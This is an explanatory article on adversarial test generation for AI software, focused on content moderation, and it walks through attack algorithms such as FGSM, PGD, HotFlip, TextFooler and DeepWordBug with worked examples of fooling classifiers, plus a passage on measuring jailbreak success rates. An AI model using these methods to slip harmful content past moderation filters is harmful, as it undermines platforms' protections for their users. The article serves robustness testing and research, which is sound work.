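# Adversarial test-case generation for AI software, and its limits on content moderation systems

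## What is an adversarial test case for AI software?

An adversarial test case is an input built to make a piece of AI software give a wrong answer. AI software means any program whose answers come at least partly from a trained model. The usual method is to take an input that the software handles correctly, change it in a way that should not affect the answer, and check whether the answer changes. Adversarial test-case generation is the automatic production of such inputs, so that developers can find weaknesses before they cause harm. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers, driving software, language models and content moderation systems, which decide whether a post or picture breaks a platform's rules on matters such as hate speech, spam or sexual content.

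*Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) gives a simple example using an image classifier distributed with PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. The classifier correctly labels a photograph as a white shark, but labels it "washbasin" when the photograph is flipped left to right.

### Why ordinary testing breaks down

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) explain ordinary testing with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A test consists of an input (say, 1900), the program, its output ("false"), and a test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. An oracle is easy to find here because the calendar has an exact rule. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so "false" is correct for 1900.

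A spam filter has no rule for each input. It learns its behaviour from examples its developers collect. A platform's content policy is only a few general sentences. For example, Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, has a "rude" label for crude or disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", but somebody still has to decide whether a given post fits that description.

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of reliably judging a program's output. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" programs. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, repeats Davis and Weyuker's remark that if people knew the correct answer, they would not need to write the program. The problem is more complicated for AI agents, in which a language model works through many steps and uses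 tools. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that one request to an agent can have several acceptable answers, so the oracle has to accept a range of answers and still catch real failures.

Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that having people label the answers stops working at scale, because gaining confidence in a language model can take millions of test inputs and the labellers may not agree on what "correct" means. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, an audit of Bluesky's moderation by Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), two of the researchers read 1,000 random posts and, with a third to break ties, found 27 harmful ones. At that rate, finding 1,000 naturally occurring violations would require two people to each read about 37,000 posts. The two readers also disagreed on 173 of the 2,000 posts they labelled in all. Of the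 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, the researchers judged only 51% to be unsafe, partly because they saw replies without the conversation around them.

Adversarial testing needs far fewer labels, because a tester can tell that flipping a photograph should not change the software's answer without knowing what the photograph shows. A rule about how answers should or should not change between related inputs is called a metamorphic relation.

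### The parts of a test case

Suppose a forum bans advertisements for umbrellas, and its filter correctly flags the message "Buy cheap umbrellas here". That message is the seed, the original input from which a tester makes test cases. Adding an extra "l" to "umbrellas" is a perturbation, and the misspelt message is the test case. If the filter lets it through, the tester has a failing test, meaning the software appears to have given a wrong answer.

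A test case that appears to show an error may not show a real one. Suppose the tester's program swaps in a word it wrongly treats as a synonym and produces "Buy cheap shelters here". The filter lets this through too, but it is right to do so because the message no longer advertises umbrellas. A failing test that shows no real error is a false alarm. It occurs when the change alters the input's meaning or turns it into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues describe false alarms as rare in ordinary software testing but prevalent in machine learning testing, and they attribute the difference to the lack of reliable oracles.

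For images there is a tidy way to state which changes should not matter. Let h(x) be the model's answer to input x. The model is locally robust at x if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ

where ‖x − x′‖ measures how far apart the two inputs are and δ is a small limit. If no pixel moves by more than a shade or two, the shark is still a shark. Text has no equally convenient distance. One letter separates "now" from "not", and a complete rewording can leave the meaning alone.

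Testers also differ in how much they know about the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attack as one with minimal knowledge or none, where the attacker may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. In gray-box attacks, which fall between the two, the attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. A company can run white-box tests on its own moderation model, while outside researchers who study a commercial service nearly always run black-box tests. Robustness shown under white-box testing implies robustness against black-box attackers, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but the reverse does not hold.

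### Attacks and tests

An attacker who wants to get one message past a filter needs only one version that works, however rare the weakness it exploits. A tester wants to know which kinds of change the software mishandles, and how often, so that developers can decide what to repair. Five hundred variants of a single trick may be useful to an attacker, but they make a poor test because they cover only one kind of change.

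The same difference shows up in the mathematics. Carlini and colleagues write one common measure of robustness as

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε

Here f is the model, y is the right answer, L is the size of the error, D is a distance, ε is the amount of change the attacker may make, and E is the average over inputs. The maximum means that only the worst permitted change counts for each input. It is usually impossible to compute exactly, so testers have to search for it. Replacing the maximum with an average would measure typical behaviour, which could be estimated by sampling a few hundred cases.

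Worst-case scoring treats an input as lost if any permitted change breaks it. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that a defence can then work against most of the permitted changes to every input and still score 0%, the same as no defence. Random testing, by contrast, can miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing it. Such a fault hardly matters if inputs arrive by chance, but it matters a good deal in moderation, where some people are looking for faults.

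The two approaches also tend to find different failures. A typical attack stops as soon as the label flips, for instance when the model's probability for the right answer has dropped to 0.49 and that for a wrong one has risen to 0.51, so its failures lie close to the model's decision boundary. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (2020) contrasts this with two testing tools, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, which mutate inputs more freely. They can push the right answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.10 in one step, so their failures can lie well past the boundary. *NPC* (2022), a paper on measuring how much of a network's decision logic a test suite exercises, predicts that testing will yield more diverse errors because it tries to reach different parts of the logic, while attacks tend to produce similar examples from one seed.

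Still, the two fields often borrow from each other. Both need an input that is close to the seed but changes the answer, and a search algorithm works the same way whatever its user intends. Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for studying adversarial inputs: security, bounding worst-case behaviour in an unpredictable environment, and measuring how far machines remain from human abilities. Ahuja and colleagues list adversarial perturbation as one of several testing techniques.

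Borrowing attack methods to generate test cases can take much more computing time. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares its testing tool for text moderation with two published attack methods on the same kind of model. The attacks took about 70 and 600 times as long as the tool because they query the model repeatedly for each seed, while the tool needs one query per test case.

### Inside a moderation system

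A moderation system includes other stages besides the model, and any of them can cause a test to fail. In a typical text system, the first stage is clean-up, which removes stray symbols and converts fancy lettering to plain letters. Wang and colleagues cite a patent from the Chinese search company Baidu that describes both operations. Word lists and hand-written rules come next. Based on the companies' technical documents, Wang and colleagues say that commercial moderation software typically combines such rules with a neural network, and that Baidu's service has a huge list of banned words.

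*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), an audit of five commercial text moderation services, describes how each returns confidence scores for categories of harmful speech rather than a verdict of "allowed" or "forbidden". Whoever runs the website picks a threshold and can delete posts that score above it, add a warning label or age barrier, hold them temporarily, or stop recommending them. Some sites send only posts with scores near the threshold to a human moderator. Jigsaw, the Google company behind Perspective, one of the five services, advises against full automation.

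Bluesky's image moderation is a useful example of these later stages because much of the system is public. A commercial classifier from Hive scores each image on 128 classes. A program called Automod then applies fixed rules to the scores. A self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the "self-harm" label, and a sexual-activity score of at least 0.90 triggers "porn", according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). By default, users never see posts labelled "porn" in their feeds, get a warning before those labelled "self-harm", and see those labelled "nudity" as normal.

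A picture that scores 0.89 for sexual activity therefore gets no label from that rule. To find misses, Singh and colleagues picked 336 unlabelled pictures that closely resembled labelled ones, and two annotators agreed that 36 of those the system had passed were unsafe. In 22 cases the classifier had given a relevant score between 0.55 and the threshold. In the other 14 it had given high scores only to classes that no rule uses. So in many of these cases the classifier had produced a signal that the rules did not use. The researchers chose the pictures for their resemblance to known violations, so they are not a random sample. They also ran the public version of Automod, which agreed with Bluesky's actual labels 92.6% of the time but may not match the live rules exactly.

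A content moderation system can miss a violation, or it can flag something that breaks no rule, which is over-moderation. For a given model, raising the threshold for flagging means fewer wrongful flags and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Hartmann and colleagues measured both errors in 2024 on test sets that were half hateful and half harmless. On a set of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On a different set, of longer and more explicit comments, Google's Natural Language service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless texts and missed 1.8% of the hateful ones. Bluesky leans towards missing violations. In the sample of 1,000 random posts, it had labelled 6 of the 27 harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, though 27 is a small number for estimating a rate.

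### Two rates and how to read them

Testers usually sum up their results in one of two figures. The error finding rate (EFR), as Wang and colleagues define it, is

EFR = test cases that the software gets wrong ÷ test cases generated

The attack success rate (ASR) looks only at inputs that the software judged correctly to begin with:

ASR = inputs whose correct judgement flips after the change ÷ inputs first judged correctly

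The two numbers are equal if the software got every seed input right and each seed yields exactly one test case.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 messages that break the rules, and the system flags 800 of them. The tester uses those 800 as seeds and alters each one once, and 200 now pass. Both rates are 200 ÷ 800, or 25%. Neither rate includes the 200 messages the system missed before anyone altered anything. If those would still pass after the same change, 400 of the 1,000 violations now get past the system, or 40%.

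The gap can be much larger than that. Wang and colleagues began with 1,000 spam messages, of which Baidu's service flagged 280. One kind of perturbation then reached an EFR of 51%, or about 143 messages if each seed produced one test case. Together with the 720 that passed unaltered, these make up roughly 86% of the original spam. Some of the 720 may be messages that the dataset's makers considered spam but Baidu's policy allows. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem in its tests of image moderation by ignoring the dataset's labels and starting from whatever each service first flagged as unsafe. This separates robustness from accuracy, but if a service wrongly flags a harmless picture and then passes the altered copy, that counts as a successful attack in the ASR, even though the second answer is right.

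The two rates can differ when a seed yields several test cases. Suppose each of the 800 seeds has five variants, and 400 of the 4,000 test cases pass. The EFR is 10%. If one success is enough to count a seed as broken, the ASR is 50% when the 400 belong to 400 different seeds, and 10% when they are all five variants of the same 80 seeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this sort of mismatch in published work on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. If each independent try has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is 98% for p = 1% and K = 392.

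Errors in the oracle also distort the measured failure rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time, and an automatic judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Neither rate measures over-moderation when all the seeds are violations. A filter that flagged every message on the forum would score a perfect 0%. To detect over-moderation, a tester has to start from harmless messages and count how many the system flags.

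## How are the methods organised, and what does each target?

Someone testing the umbrella filter could misspell words at random, use the model's internals to find the letter that matters most, or copy tricks from real spammers. These approaches need different resources and tend to find different faults. Such methods differ in what access the tester needs, what guides the search for a failing test, what part of the input changes, what serves as the test oracle, and what kind of fault the tester is looking for.

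### The five questions

How much access the attacker has to a model can change a test's result considerably. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small colour photographs to withstand slight pixel changes. It labelled about 64% of altered images correctly when the attacker could not see its internals, and 46% when the attacker could.

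The term "black-box" covers several levels of access. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that they made very different assumptions. Some attackers can send trial queries, while others get a single attempt. The model may return only the top label, scores for the few most likely labels, or a score for every label. Attackers also have different amounts of data, which may or may not resemble the model's training data. In moderation, a company that rents a commercial service receives scores, but a person posting on a forum may see only whether the post stays up.

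Published attacks that use more information are not always better. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to the case where the attacker sees only the top few scores. Their attack beat all earlier attacks designed for that case but did worse than the best attacks that see only the label. They take this as a sign that researchers have neglected the top-few-scores case.

The search can follow gradients, which show how a slight change in each part of the input would affect the model's error. Computing them exactly requires white-box access. A tester with less access can use the model's output scores instead. Some tools use neuron coverage, a measure of how much of a network's internal activity the tests have exercised. Others search at random or use changes that real users have made to their messages. A language model can also write the inputs. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model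 Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular open-source tools that work this way, Promptfoo and DeepEval.

The changes a method makes to an input depend partly on the medium. Gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values vary almost continuously, but they don't apply directly to text because a letter either changes or stays the same. Testers of text software alter characters, swap words or add whole sentences. Others add noise to recorded speech, or change a message's layout by splitting it across lines or placing it inside a picture.

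The most common oracle is the expectation that the seed's label will still hold for the altered input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead gives the same input to several models built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. A tester can also write down the expected answer or ask a language model to judge the output.

Language models complicate the oracle because they can answer the same prompt differently across runs. Dobslaw and colleagues therefore distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines several. A test that the output follows a file format should pass only if every run does. For a softer requirement such as politeness, a majority may be enough. In early 2025 they examined Promptfoo, DeepEval and a third tool, Giskard, and found that none could combine repeated runs of the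 same input into one verdict.

The last question is which fault a method looks for. Most of the methods here look for instability, meaning that a small change to the input flips the answer. A second kind of fault is a missing capability. If the umbrella filter flags "I have never sold umbrellas", it may not understand negation. It could also flag every misspelt version of that sentence, in which case its answers would be stable but wrong. CheckList, a framework from 2020, runs suites of basic tests for such gaps. A third kind of fault is unequal treatment. Zhang and colleagues report that Themis, a fairness testing tool, found discrimination by gender, marital status or race against as many as 77.2% of the individuals in the datasets it examined. Testers of chatbots and other generative systems also look for harmful output, such as offensive language or encouragement to do something dangerous.

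### Twelve methods compared

The table applies the five questions to twelve methods. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the main attack that Mądry and colleagues used. A transfer attack works on a surrogate, a local model that stands in for the target, and then tries the result on the target. The DeepHunter entry draws on *RobOT* (2021), and the entry for DeepTest, a tool for self-driving software, draws on Ahuja and colleagues. MTTM is the text moderation tool by Wang and colleagues.

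| Method | Access | What guides the search | What changes | Oracle | Fault sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | White-box | Gradients | Pixels | Label should hold | Instability |
| Transfer attack | Surrogate model only | The surrogate's gradients | Pixels | Label should hold | Instability |
| DeepXplore | White-box | Gradients and neuron coverage | Pixels or file contents | Several models should agree | Errors on rare inputs |
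| DeepHunter | White-box | Neuron coverage and chance | Pixels | Label should hold | Instability |
| DeepTest | White-box | Neuron coverage | Weather and lighting in road scenes | Steering should hold | Instability |
| HotFlip | White-box | Gradients | Characters or words | Label should hold | Instability |
| DeepWordBug | Black-box | Output scores | Characters | Label should hold | Instability |
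| TextFooler | Black-box | Output scores | Words | Label should hold | Instability |
| Themis | Black-box | Chance | Personal details such as gender | Decision should hold | Unequal treatment |
| CheckList | Black-box | The tester's list of skills | Words and sentences | Expected answer or stated rule | Missing capability |
| MTTM | Black-box | Observed user behaviour | Characters, words and sentences | Flagged text should stay flagged | Instability |
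| Promptfoo | Black-box | A language model | Whole prompts | Fixed checks or a model as judge | Harmful output, among others |

Eight of the twelve methods target instability. This partly reflects which methods the table includes, but the literature has a similar emphasis, with 93 of the 144 papers in Zhang and colleagues' survey centring on correctness and robustness. None of the twelve mainly targets over-moderation, although a tester could write CheckList tests for it.

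### The four parts of a text attack

DeepWordBug and TextFooler differ in only one column of the table. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, offer a finer description, which they built into a software toolkit of the same name. They divide a text attack into four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the model's output counts as a success for the attack. The goal may be any wrong label, or one particular wrong label.
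- The constraints decide whether an altered text is acceptable, for instance by limiting the share of words that may change.
- The transformation produces the possible changes, such as every available synonym for a word.
- The search method chooses which changes to try, and in what order.

In symbols, the attack starts from a seed x and looks for a text x′ such that

G(f(x′)) = 1 and Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every constraint i

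where f is the model, G is the goal function, each C is a constraint, and 1 means "satisfied". The transformation determines which texts x′ the attack can reach, and the search method determines which of those it actually tries.

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, shows how the parts work together. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

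TextFooler's goal is to make the classifier give any wrong label. Its transformation swaps a word for one of its nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Three constraints filter the candidates. The new word must lie close enough to the old one, it must be the same part of speech, and the new sentence must be similar in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate language model. TextFooler also does not replace very common words such as "the". Its search method ranks the words by their importance to the classifier's answer and replaces them in that order.

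Two of the four parts together act as an oracle, though none of the four is called one. The goal function checks that the label changed, and the constraints are meant to ensure that the correct label is still the original one. If the constraints accept "shelters" as a replacement for "umbrellas", the toolkit records a success that a human reader would consider a false alarm.

The scheme shows how much the methods share. Of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues broke down into parts, 13 are designed to produce a wrong label and eight use the same search method as TextFooler. A researcher can often build a new attack by replacing one part. For example, a researcher can keep three of TextFooler's parts and replace its goal function to attack translation software, aiming to change every word of the translation.

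Input reduction, one of the 16 methods, reverses the usual goal by deleting as many words as it can without changing the label. If an umbrella advertisement is still flagged after the word "umbrellas" is deleted, the filter may be relying on something irrelevant.

The four parts also help in interpreting success rates. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler and a genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts, against the same film-review model. Both attacks draw replacement words from the same embedding, and both changed about 19% of the words in a review. TextFooler succeeded 88.7% of the time and the genetic attack 40.7%. The attacks also differ in their constraints, so this gap does not show that TextFooler has the better search method. The genetic attack may change at most a fifth of the words, and a language model checks whether each new word suits its context.

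The scheme fits MTTM less well. MTTM applies a fixed set of changes, so it involves almost no search. Its main contribution is the choice of changes, but none of the scheme's four parts covers whether a change came from a thesaurus or from the habits of real spammers.

### How surveys divide the field

*TextAttack* covers only attacks on text. Surveys of the wider field use broader divisions, and each leaves something out.

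One way to organise the methods is by the tradition they come from. *Research on Deep Neural Network Testing Techniques* (2024) sorts them into three groups: methods based on test adequacy (how thorough a set of tests is), methods adapted from traditional software testing, and methods based on adversarial samples. Ahuja and colleagues list four adapted methods: metamorphic testing; differential testing, which compares several models, as DeepXplore does; mutation testing, which plants small faults to see whether the tests detect them; and combinatorial testing, which tries combinations of input conditions. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, cover testing and adversarial attacks in separate chapters. They argue that attacks cannot directly certify a system because they do not provide clear evidence that it is safe.

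These groups overlap. DeepXplore belongs in all three groups of the 2024 survey, since it tries to raise neuron coverage, compares models and follows gradients. Huang and colleagues treat rotating an image as an adversarial attack, while Ahuja and colleagues treat it as metamorphic testing. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiment, a classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99.3% to 57.0% at the largest rotation setting. Whichever label is used, a developer would need to know how many of those digits a person could still read.

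Other surveys group methods by stage of work. Zhang and colleagues separate generating inputs, finding an oracle, judging whether the tests are adequate, and sorting the resulting bug reports. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) divides 89 papers into those that measure coverage, generate inputs, or choose which inputs are worth labelling. *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses the stages of product development, placing attacks that corrupt the training data in the early stages and attacks that alter inputs in testing and deployment.

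Dividing methods by stage helps with planning, but it groups a tool that alters road scenes with one that misspells words, because both generate inputs. Zhang and colleagues partly solve this by also sorting papers by the property under test, the application and the component that may contain the bug. Their components are the data, the learning program and the programming framework, which all go into building a model but don't include a moderation system's word lists and thresholds. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly criticise security research for often studying models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger pipelines.

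Security taxonomies start from the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In this scheme, getting an umbrella advertisement past a filter is an evasion attack, which violates the system's integrity. Other attackers try to make a system unavailable or to extract private information. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, where someone gets around developers' restrictions on a model.

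This division leaves out faults that occur without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary inaccuracy, so their taxonomy does not cover a filter that deletes an innocent comment by mistake or misses spam nobody has altered.

Sorting by knowledge also groups together tests with little in common. A program that makes random typing errors and a tool based on real users' tricks both count as black-box. The difference matters if Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) are right, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. Wang and colleagues' sample of messages from four online platforms suggests the same is true of moderation. Their annotators judged 1,476 of the messages toxic, and thought the writers had deliberately altered only 121 of those to get past a filter.

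## How do attacks search for an input that changes the answer?

Most attacks start from an input that the model labels correctly and search for the smallest change that produces a different label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the first systematic study of the problem, stated it for images:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is the image as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, r is the change, f is the model, and l is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The last condition keeps every pixel in the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is generally too hard for a neural network, so the 2013 paper replaced the first condition with a penalty and minimised

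c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is small when the model favours label l, and c sets how much the size of the change counts. A standard optimisation program can handle this version. The attacker runs the program with different values of c until it returns a picture that is close to the original and gets the wrong label.

Mądry and colleagues instead limit the size of the change and search within that limit for the input with the highest loss. This suits a tester who wants a single figure, such as a model's accuracy when each pixel can change by at most 4/255, which is four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance an attack finds can never be shorter than the true minimum, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

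### One step along the gradient

A model with three input features might compute the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and answer "yes" when the score is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the answer is "yes".

Suppose an attacker may move each feature by at most 0.1. The score falls furthest if every feature moves against the sign of its weight, so the attacker lowers the first and third and raises the second. The new input is (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) and its score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.0 = −0.1. The score has dropped by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, and the answer is now "no". Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.1, only this one flips the answer.

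A smaller step would have been enough, but how much smaller depends on how the attacker measures size. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) lists three common measures. If size is the largest change to any one feature, the answer flips once each feature moves by slightly more than 0.083 (0.5 ÷ 6). If size is straight-line distance, the shortest step moves the features in proportion to their weights and is about 0.134 long. If size is the number of features changed, changing only the second feature is enough, provided it rises by more than 0.167.

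A neural network is not linear, but very close to an input x its loss behaves almost as if it were:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ

Each g is the gradient for one feature, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. If no feature may move by more than ε, each term in the sum is largest when δ has the same sign as g and the full size ε. The best step is therefore

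x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where y is the right label and ∇ₓL is the list of all the gradients. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as a much cheaper alternative to the 2013 optimisation. It needs one gradient calculation per picture. For a linear model with two classes the method is exact, and it gives the same step as in the three-feature example.

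Goodfellow and colleagues also used this reasoning to explain why tiny changes can have a large effect. If a linear model has n features and its weights have an average size of m, the step changes the score by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to notice in each value can add up to a large change in the score. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights were the same size, random changes would typically shift the score by only √n × ε × m, which is 388 times less for such a picture.

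In early tests, shifting each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the full range raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

This account assumes that real networks are roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by counting the separate linear pieces in a network along a given direction. It found more pieces in the direction of the fast gradient sign step than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation. The fast gradient sign method works anyway, but if the gradient changes along the step, it makes sense to recompute it.

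### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than the overall limit ε. Π stands for projection, which moves the input to the nearest permitted one. If a pixel started at 0.50 and the limit is 0.03, any value above 0.53 becomes 0.53. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit and may repeat the search from others.

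The loss of a neural network has many local peaks, so a search like this could get stuck on a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around individual pictures. The runs ended at clearly different images but reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is empirical, and they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

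*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that uses the same idea to look for the smallest change that flips the model's label. The attack moves the input to where the label would flip if the model were linear, then repeats the calculation from there.

A single-step attack can make a model look more robust than it is when the developer has trained the model to resist that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images made with the fast gradient sign method, and its error rate on new images made the same way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Yet images made to fool the original network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the new one. An attacker with white-box access to the new network should do at least as well as one without it, so the single step must have missed some changes that worked.

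Many later defences had a similar problem. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many relied on gradient masking, in which the gradients stop being useful to an attacker although harmful changes still exist. Stronger attacks then broke these models. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose. They used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

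### Why text is harder

An attacker can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but words are discrete, with nothing between "film" and "movie". The attacker can follow a gradient through a word embedding, but the resulting point rarely corresponds to an actual word. One early method therefore moved to the nearest real word. Gao and colleagues point out that this word may be completely unrelated, because closeness in the embedding does not guarantee similarity in meaning.

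Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients without leaving the set of real characters. Their method represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that letter. Replacing letter a with letter b removes the 1 from a's place and puts it in b's, so the estimated rise in the loss is

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

If the gradient at some position is 0.1 for the current letter and 0.7 for "p", putting a "p" there should raise the loss by about 0.6. One run of the model and one gradient calculation are enough to rank every possible swap. Testing the swaps directly would take 6,900 runs for a 100-character headline and a 70-character alphabet.

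These are only estimates, and a swap changes the input much more than a slight change of brightness does. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising versions of the text, recalculates the gradients for each, and adds another swap. In one example, a classifier labeled a news item about Soweto's 100th birthday "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the answer to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip could make this classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than nine texts in ten.

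Swapping whole words proved much harder. The gradient can rank word swaps in the same way, but the top-ranked swap may turn "good" into "bad", which should change the label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to be similar to the old one and the same part of speech. With these restrictions, one or two swaps could change the classifier's answer for only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

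### TextFooler on a film review

TextFooler replaces as many words as it takes to change the classifier's answer, and it does not use gradients. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review that a classifier correctly labelled negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack proceeds as follows.

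1. It removes each word in turn and records how far the score for "negative" falls. Suppose the score is 0.90 for the full sentence and 0.60 without "contrived". The importance of "contrived" is then 0.30. If removing a word changes the label, the rise in the new label's score counts as well. The attack then sorts the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, it lists up to 50 near-synonyms, each with a similarity to the original of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical.
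3. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate language model to check that the new sentence is close enough in meaning to the old one.
4. It sends the surviving sentences to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score for "negative" the most and moves on to the next word.

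In this case "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances", "totally" became "fully", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

The third step, the sentence check, filters out some strange suggestions. In the phrase "like a south of the border melrose place", the full attack replaced "place" with "spot", but without the check it chose "mise". The attack also succeeded more often without the check, which is a reason to be wary of high success rates. These results don't show how often the altered texts keep their meaning.

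In 2019, Jin and colleagues tested an attack on models including BERT, then a leading language model, which they had trained to classify short film reviews. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. It used 166 queries on average for reviews of about 20 words, and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

Most of this success depended on the ranking in the first step. When the attack changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%.

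### Other ways to choose and replace words

DeepWordBug, the method of Gao and colleagues, also ranks words by their effect on the score, but then misspells them. It swaps two letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one. For example, it changes "heart" to "herat" in "this film has a special place in my heart". Many models of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word, so a misspelling could hide an important word from the model while a person could still read it. DeepWordBug can rank words by replacing each with "unknown" and measuring how the score changes. For models that read in order, it can also measure the change as each word is added, starting from the beginning or the end of the text.

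*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines misspellings with synonyms. It uses five kinds of change, which can turn "foolish" into "folish" or "silly", for example. For each important word, the attack tries all five and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. It saves queries on long texts by first scoring whole sentences and skipping those the model labels differently from the full text. If the model's internals are available, the attack ranks words by gradient instead.

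The ranking in these attacks has a weakness, because an important word may have no useful replacement. PWWS, or probability weighted word saliency, deals with this by finding the best replacement for every word before deciding on the order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, rank word i by

Hᵢ = φ(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

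Sᵢ is how much the right label's probability falls when the word is set to "unknown", φ rescales these values to add up to 1, and ΔPᵢ is how much the probability falls when the word is swapped for its best replacement.

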